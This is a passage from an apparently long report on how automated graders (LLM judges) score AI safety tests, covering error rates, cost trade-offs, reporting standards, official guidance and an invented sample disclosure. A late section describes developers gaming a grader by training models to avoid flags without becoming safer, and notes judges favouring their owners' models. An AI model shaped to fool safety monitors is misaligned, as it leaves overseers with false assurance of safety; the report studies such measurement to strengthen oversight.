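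$$0.02 \cdot \text{sensitivity} + 0.98 \cdot (1 - \text{specificity}) \le 0.05$$

$$0.10 \cdot \text{sensitivity} + 0.90 \cdot (1 - \text{specificity}) > 0.05$$

With perfect sensitivity, the first condition needs a specificity of about 97%. With no false alarms, the second needs a sensitivity above 50%. Both minimums should be somewhat higher to allow for chance. A grader that barely meets the 0.90 rule would fail, because it would flag 10% of a harmless model's outputs and 11.6% of the outputs from a model with a true rate of 2%, so the developer would never release any model. Moving the cut-off to account for the grader's errors, as in Feng and colleagues' test, would help.

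When people read every flagged output, false alarms take up reading time instead of distorting the score, so the required specificity depends on how many false alarms they have time to read. A team that can read 200 false alarms from 10,000 mostly safe outputs needs a specificity of about 98%. The HarmBench classifier's 1,920 false alarms would take 32 hours to read at one minute each, which is feasible for a major release. Sensitivity becomes the main concern, because nobody reads the harmful outputs that the grader marks as safe.

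If each verdict leads to a separate action, such as opening an investigation, the tester can compare graders by the cost of their mistakes. Let $C_m$ be the cost of missing a harmful output and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm. The average cost per output is

$$\theta(1 - \text{sensitivity})\,C_m + (1 - \theta)(1 - \text{specificity})\,C_f$$

Under this formula, the grader that Goel and colleagues chose is better than their fourth candidate if a miss is more than 3.1 times as bad as a false alarm, assuming 20% of outputs are harmful. If 5% are harmful, a miss would have to be about 15 times as bad, and if 1% are, about 77 times. Someone who prefers to avoid missed harm therefore still needs to estimate how common harm is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm before choosing between the two graders.

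### Three forms of standard

A fixed accuracy floor is the easiest standard to state and check. It suits early research, where it only needs to exclude plainly broken graders and other researchers can repeat the work. It is a poor way to choose among graders that work to some degree. In the table of MLCommons candidates, the second and fourth graders are both 82.0% accurate on a model with a true rate of 20%, but one would measure that rate as 4.1% and the other as 22.6%. An 80% floor would admit both and reject the grader that MLCommons chose.

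Adding a minimum kappa excludes the second candidate, whose kappa would be about 0.20. But with the same error rates, the chosen grader would have a kappa of 0.53 on a balanced set and 0.39 on a set with 20% harmful outputs, so it would meet the benchmark tier's 0.40 minimum only on the balanced set.

Separate minimums for detecting harm and avoiding false alarms suit public benchmarks, which grade many models, and any process in which people review what the grader flags. These minimums don't depend on how common harm is, and they can reflect who is affected by each kind of mistake. If a release test misses harm, most of the damage falls on users and the people they might hurt. A false alarm mainly hurts the developer, by delaying the model or lowering its grade, though users may also have to wait for a useful model.

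The party that chooses the grader often gains from one kind of error. A grader that misses harm makes a developer's model look safer and a researcher's new defence look more effective, while one that raises false alarms makes a new attack look more successful. Separate minimum accuracies for harmful and harmless outputs limit how far either error can be exploited, especially if an outside party sets them.

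The third form limits the uncertainty of the final score instead of the grader's error rates. A regulator could require the upper end of a model's corrected interval to fall below an agreed limit, or the interval to be no wider than a few percentage points. This form suits release and certification decisions about a particular model. Because the interval depends on the grader's errors, the number of test outputs and the number of human labels, a developer can make up for a weaker grader by paying for more labels.

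The wording of the rule determines who bears the consequences of the remaining uncertainty. If the developer must show that the harmful-output rate is below the limit, a wide interval blocks the release, which gives the developer a reason to pay for better measurement. If a regulator must instead show that the rate is above the limit, a wide interval allows the release and the public bears the risk.

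Goel and colleagues suggest a related option for future versions of their benchmark. The organisers would decide in advance how precisely they need to know the grader's error rate and how large a chance of failure they will accept. The precision target would normally be a percentage of the error rate, so a 20% tolerance would mean that an error rate of 5% had to be known to within one percentage point. Below a minimum error rate set by the organisers, the target would become an absolute number. Goel and colleagues say that a method which stops labelling once it reaches the target often needs about an eighth as many human labels. But this rule limits only the uncertainty about the grader's error rate. A grader known precisely to be wrong 40% of the time would satisfy it, so the organisers would still need a limit on the final score.

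A limit on uncertainty also gives developers a reason to label the new model's own outputs. In the earlier audio grader example, with a true rate of 7.4%, suppose a rule required a margin of no more than 3 percentage points either way. A score corrected with 500 labelled outputs from other models would fail, but a score based on 500 labelled outputs from the new model would pass, with or without the grader.

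## What should be disclosed beside a safety score

Outsiders can check a safety score against any of these standards only if the tester publishes enough about the grader. Each item below helps a reader detect a particular fault, such as a grader that changed between two tests. Several groups have proposed reporting formats, and governments have started to issue guidance, but the proposed formats include little about how often a grader marks safe outputs as unsafe or unsafe outputs as safe.

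### The grader and the rule it applies

The tester should give the grader's exact version. As Failure-First points out, OpenAI has updated the model behind the name "GPT-4", so a reader who sees only that name can't tell whether a score changed because of the tested model or the grader. For an LLM judge, the tester should also disclose the prompt, temperature, number of calls per output and any threshold. The underlying model matters as much as the procedure, as StrongREJECT showed by getting very different results with two models.

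For a dedicated classifier, the reader needs to know the base model and the source of its training labels. According to Failure-First, StrongREJECT's smaller grader was trained on labels from GPT-4 Turbo. If that grader and GPT-4 Turbo both label a reply safe, their agreement is weak evidence that it is safe, because the grader was trained to reproduce GPT-4 Turbo's labels.

The tester should publish the written definition of harm, because it shows whether a score counts all attempts at harmful help or only help that is usable. If the test tries each request many times, the tester should also state the number of tries and how many must be flagged for the attack to count as a success. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a high attack success rate comes from harmful outputs or from false alarms over thousands of tries.

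### The human labels

A description of the calibration set lets readers judge whether the grader's error rates apply to the test. It should cover the models, attacks, topics and languages behind the labelled outputs, and how the tester selected those outputs. The tester should also disclose whether anyone used the same labels to write the grading prompt, and should report the number of annotators and how often they agreed, so readers can judge how far to trust the labels.

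The tester should publish all four counts from the confusion matrix. Readers can use them to calculate sensitivity, specificity, their confidence intervals and other measures they prefer. An agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the errors make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Raw rates, corrected rates and missing verdicts

The gap between the raw and corrected rates shows how much of the score comes from grader error. The tester should disclose the raw rate and the correction method so that others can redo the calculation with different assumptions.

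Some outputs get no verdict because the grader refuses to read them or returns something unusable. Failure-First reports that its grader failed on 44% of long multi-turn records, and it excludes those records from its attack success rates. If 30% of the graded records were harmful, the rate across all the records could be anywhere from 17% to 61%. Readers therefore need to know how many verdicts are missing and how the tester counted them in the score.

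The rates and the grader's error counts should also be broken down by harm category. A low rate for one category may mean that the model handles it well or that the grader doesn't recognise that kind of harm, and only separate error counts can distinguish the two.

### Ownership and updates

A company that grades its own model with its own grader has an interest in the result, and LLM judges sometimes favour outputs from themselves or related models. Failure-First cites an estimate of 10% to 25% for this self-preference, but notes that the figure comes from general tasks and may not hold for safety.

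Readers can't tell which way a grader errs just from knowing that it shares an owner with the model it grades. In the MultiBreak comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini missed nearly all the harm in DeepSeek's replies, which made a competitor look safer. An ownership statement is therefore useful mainly as a reason to ask for the grader's error rates on each company's outputs.

When a tester changes the grader, old and new scores stop being comparable. Raising specificity from 95% to 97% would lower the reported score of a nearly harmless model by about two percentage points, even if the model stayed the same. Testers can prevent this by pinning the grader, which means using the same version for the life of a test. If the provider plans to withdraw that version, the tester can first run the old and new graders on the same stored outputs and publish both scores. A pinned grader may still misclassify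 a new model's replies, so each model needs its own human check.

### A sample disclosure

Every name and number in this example is invented. The intervals are 95% intervals.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Tested model | Heron 2 from Example Labs, with its release safeguards on |
| Test | 5,000 prompts, one reply each; 1,000 of the prompts ask for financial advice |
| Grader | Heron 1, version of 3 March 2026, temperature 0, one call per reply |
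| Prompt and rule | Grading prompt 4 and the labelling guide, both published in full |
| Calibration set | 600 replies drawn at random from the 5,000; none used to write the prompt |
| Human labels | Two annotators, who agreed on 558 replies (93%, kappa 0.55); a third settled the other 42 |
| Sensitivity | 42 of 48 harmful replies: 87.5% (75.3% to 94.1%) |
| Specificity | 524 of 552 safe replies: 94.9% (92.8% to 96.5%) |
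| Raw rate | 620 of 5,000 flagged: 12.4% |
| Corrected rate | 8.4% (6.8% to 10.1%), using PPI++ |
| Effect of disputed labels | People's rate in the sample is 5.0% if all 42 disputed replies count as safe, 12.0% if all count as harmful |
| Missing verdicts | None |
| Financial advice | Grader flagged 95 of 1,000 (9.5%); people found 12 of 120 harmful (10.0%), and the grader caught 7 of the 12 |
| Other topics | Grader flagged 525 of 4,000 (13.1%); people found 36 of 480 harmful (7.5%), and the grader caught 35 of the 36 |
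| Ownership | Example Labs built both the grader and the tested model |
| Updates | Version fixed for 2026; any replacement will regrade all stored replies |

An interval on the raw rate alone would run from 11.5% to 13.3% and exclude the corrected rate. The calibration replies come from the test itself, so nobody has to assume that error rates measured on another model apply to this one.

The grader missed 5 of the 12 harmful replies about finance but only 1 of the 36 on other topics, a difference that is visible only when the results are broken down by topic. A difference in sensitivity that large is unlikely to be chance, even with so few harmful replies. The raw rates make Heron 2 look safer on financial advice than on other topics, but people found at least as much harm in the financial replies.

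The disputed labels give a range of 5.0% to 12.0%, which is wider than the interval around the corrected rate. If a release rule set the limit at 10%, Example Labs would need a clearer definition of harm as well as more labels.

### Three proposals for reporting

Failure-First, the small project whose accuracy tiers an AI agent drafted, proposes an evaluator card with five fields: the grader's identity, its origin, its known limitations, conflicts of interest, and what happens when the grader changes. The card is a short structured file, so software can collect and compare cards from many benchmarks.

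The published template doesn't require any measure of accuracy. A card is valid if it includes the grader's name, type and vendor, whether the grader has been trained further, whether its version is fixed, and a conflict-of-interest statement. The template has an optional field for agreement with another grader but none for sensitivity or specificity. In its own card, the project had to list its grader's accuracy of about 70% under "known biases".

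The project's card also contains two contradictions. According to one entry, the grader's vendor makes none of the tested models, but the statement below it lists DeepSeek as the maker of both the grader and one of the tested models. Software that read only the first entry would record no conflict of interest. According to another entry, the project has not needed to regrade old results because its grader hasn't changed, but the card also describes the replacement of an earlier grader that had left 10,944 results with unreliable verdicts. Because the card is public, outsiders can at least find such errors.

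In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, which they refined with feedback from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. A model report earns one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Only information in the report itself counts, so readers don't have to search other documents for crucial details.

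Three of the criteria cover automated graders. For full marks, the report must do the following:

- name the grader's base model and describe any changes to it;
- describe the grading process, with an example prompt and the number of grading runs per answer;
- say whether anyone compared the grader with people or another grader, and give a measure of agreement.

The third criterion has a large gap, because a developer that never checked its grader can still get full marks by briefly explaining why. The standard also accepts a comparison with another automated grader, which may share the first one's mistakes.

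Even the model answer doesn't show whether the automated grader scores consistently higher or lower than experts. In it, three experts regrade 192 of 1,920 responses, and their grades have a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the grader's. Rank correlation measures whether two graders put responses in a similar order. If the automated grader gave every response two points fewer than the experts did, the correlation would be perfect but every score would be too low. In a test of dangerous capabilities, that error would make the tested model look safer. McCaslin and colleagues state that the standard rates the quality of reporting, so a report on a badly flawed evaluation can still score well.

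Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue in *EVALUATION CARDS* that forms evaluators must fill in by hand have rarely caught on, so their system builds each card from existing databases of benchmarks, test runs and models. They based the framework on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. Each card includes warnings about missing settings, incomplete documentation, results that come only from the developer, and scores that may not be comparable. Readers can choose a research view or a policy view.

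This could cover far more results than a voluntary form, but it can collect only published information. The system's reproducibility check also relies mainly on how the tester ran the model, including its temperature and prompt template, so a result could pass even if nobody had measured the grader's accuracy.

The *STREAM* criteria and Failure-First's card work best together. *STREAM* calls for the prompt and a human comparison, and the card adds ownership and updates, which matter when a benchmark runs for years. A tester who adopted both would still need to add the four confusion-matrix counts and the corrected rate.

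### Official guidance

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, announced NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on choosing a benchmark, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, but doesn't appear to have published a final version. The announcement doesn't mention grader error rates.

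In November, NIST opened comments on a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence. The draft addresses a different kind of test, uplift studies, which measure how much a system helps people carry out a task.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* builds on the NIST draft. The Network brings together AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, and it completed the document in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document, which has no legal force, recommends that third-party evaluators validate an LLM judge against human judgements on a representative sample, check it for bias and calibration, and log its verdicts. It also suggests using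 several judges or prediction-powered inference, but it doesn't tell evaluators to report sensitivity and specificity.

The document does not cover most safety scores. It mainly covers tests of what a model can do. It excludes red-team testing, including automated tests of refusals, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Its advice on human validation does not depend on these exclusions, so a tester measuring jailbreaks could still follow it.

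The Network advises evaluators to use the same grader for every model, so that they compare the outputs rather than differences in judging. This is necessary but not enough, because Fiedler's experiments show that one grader can have very different error rates on two models.

Canada's guidance comes closest to addressing grader error in public reporting. *What information should AI evaluators share?* is a blog post from ISED, the federal department responsible for innovation and industry, and its recommendations are voluntary. It says evaluators should disclose an LLM judge's prompt and version, how far people audited its verdicts, and the evaluator's relationship with the developer. It also warns that a judge that counts refusals may make systematic mistakes that push the score in one direction.

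ISED also calls for confidence intervals on almost all results, but the interval in its example accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. A model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right receives an interval from 74% to 89%. If the judge had wrongly passed ten of those answers, the correct score would be 73%, just outside the interval. A description of the human audit would alert readers to this risk, but they would need the judge's error rates to calculate its size.

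The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has more legal weight. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. The Network notes that Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that flaws in the test don't explain its result, and external validity means that the result holds outside the test. Internal validity is hard to demonstrate when the grader's error rates are unknown, and reproducing a score requires the grader's exact version. Both points are inferences from the general requirements, because the Network's summary doesn't mention graders.

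The table compares what four of these documents ask testers to do about an automated grader. A dash means the document makes no specific request.

| Item | Failure-First card | STREAM | Network | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Exact version | Base model and changes | Record the scoring setup | Version |
| Prompt | – | Example, may be redacted | Record the scoring setup | Yes |
| Check against people | Accuracy, if available | Agreement, or a reason for not checking | Representative sample | Extent of human audit |
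| Sensitivity and specificity | – | – | – | – |
| Ownership | Yes | Developer's role in building the benchmark | – | Yes |
| Grader updates | Yes | – | Version labels for the evaluation | – |

### What testers publish now

Failure-First surveyed the graders of six benchmarks, including its own. It found that all six benchmarks name their grader, but only three fully fix its version, and none except Failure-First's own publishes a conflict-of-interest statement. The survey needs checking before anyone relies on it. For example, it marks AILuminate's grader as disclosed, although MLCommons keeps the grader's underlying models secret.

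Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the run was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside party had reported the same result, the developer's record contained none of these settings, and the outside party's contained 16.6% of them. Some of the missing settings may appear in the original reports but not in the databases. These figures aren't about graders, but a record that omits the model's temperature setting is unlikely to include the grader's specificity.

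They also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Different graders, prompts or settings could explain some of these gaps, but a reader needs the details of each run to find out.

Publications from 2025 and 2026 vary widely in what they disclose. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card warns against comparing its scores with older ones, but the warning isn't enough to put the old and new scores on the same scale. MLCommons published error rates for its jailbreak grader, but Ghosh and colleagues gave no false alarm rate in the text for the original AILuminate grader. Lin and colleagues published their audio grader's full confusion matrix, which is enough to calculate a corrected rate and an interval that includes grader error,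 but they didn't report how often their annotators agreed.

### Cost, leaks and gaming

Many testers will object to the extra work. Failure-First says that its card takes about 20 lines and that benchmark maintainers already know the answers. They do know the grader's name and version, but not its error rates, which require human labels to measure. The Heron example would need 1,242 human readings, which would take about 21 hours at one minute each, or 166 hours if each reading took an expert eight minutes.

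Checking graders is most expensive in the fields where it is most needed. RAND, a US research organisation, says expert grading is expensive and slow, but warns that LLM judges can depart from expert judgement in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields. ISED suggests matching the level of disclosure to the risk. An early research test might rely on 100 labels and report a wide interval, while a claim that a model gives no useful help with biological weapons would justify the expert time.

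A second worry is that disclosure will leak test material. Published prompts and answers can end up in the training data of later models, and details of a successful jailbreak can help attackers. Neither problem applies to the grader's version or its error counts. For sensitive material, ISED recommends sharing different amounts with the public, with trusted bodies such as government institutes, and with the developer. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer omit hazardous details if an independent party sees them and publishes a statement about them in the model report.

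Testers already keep some material private in this way. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI holds back the data for DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions built with a NIST centre, because models can learn widely distributed tests. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has also started a programme that runs models on datasets their developers can't see, beginning with models that handle images and text, on subjects such as genomics. A similar service could run safety graders on private human-labelled outputs and publish only their error rates.

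Developers could also use the disclosures to game the grader, which is why MLCommons keeps its own grader secret. Publishing error rates by category creates a smaller risk of the same kind. For example, a developer who read the Heron disclosure would know that the grader often misses harmful financial advice.

Keeping the grader's identity secret is therefore reasonable for a public ranking, provided that an independent body knows it and has checked the figures. This secrecy doesn't justify withholding the grader's overall sensitivity and specificity, which give a developer little help in getting past it. Fresh human labels also limit what gaming can achieve. If a developer trains a model to avoid flags without making it safer, the raw flag rate falls, but people reading a random sample of outputs still find the harm.

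Readers may ignore these disclosures and repeat only the headline percentage. Testers can reduce the damage by putting the corrected rate and its interval in the headline and the raw rate in the details. If they also publish the disclosures in a structured format, a site that collects scores could automatically mark any result whose grader has no published error rates.
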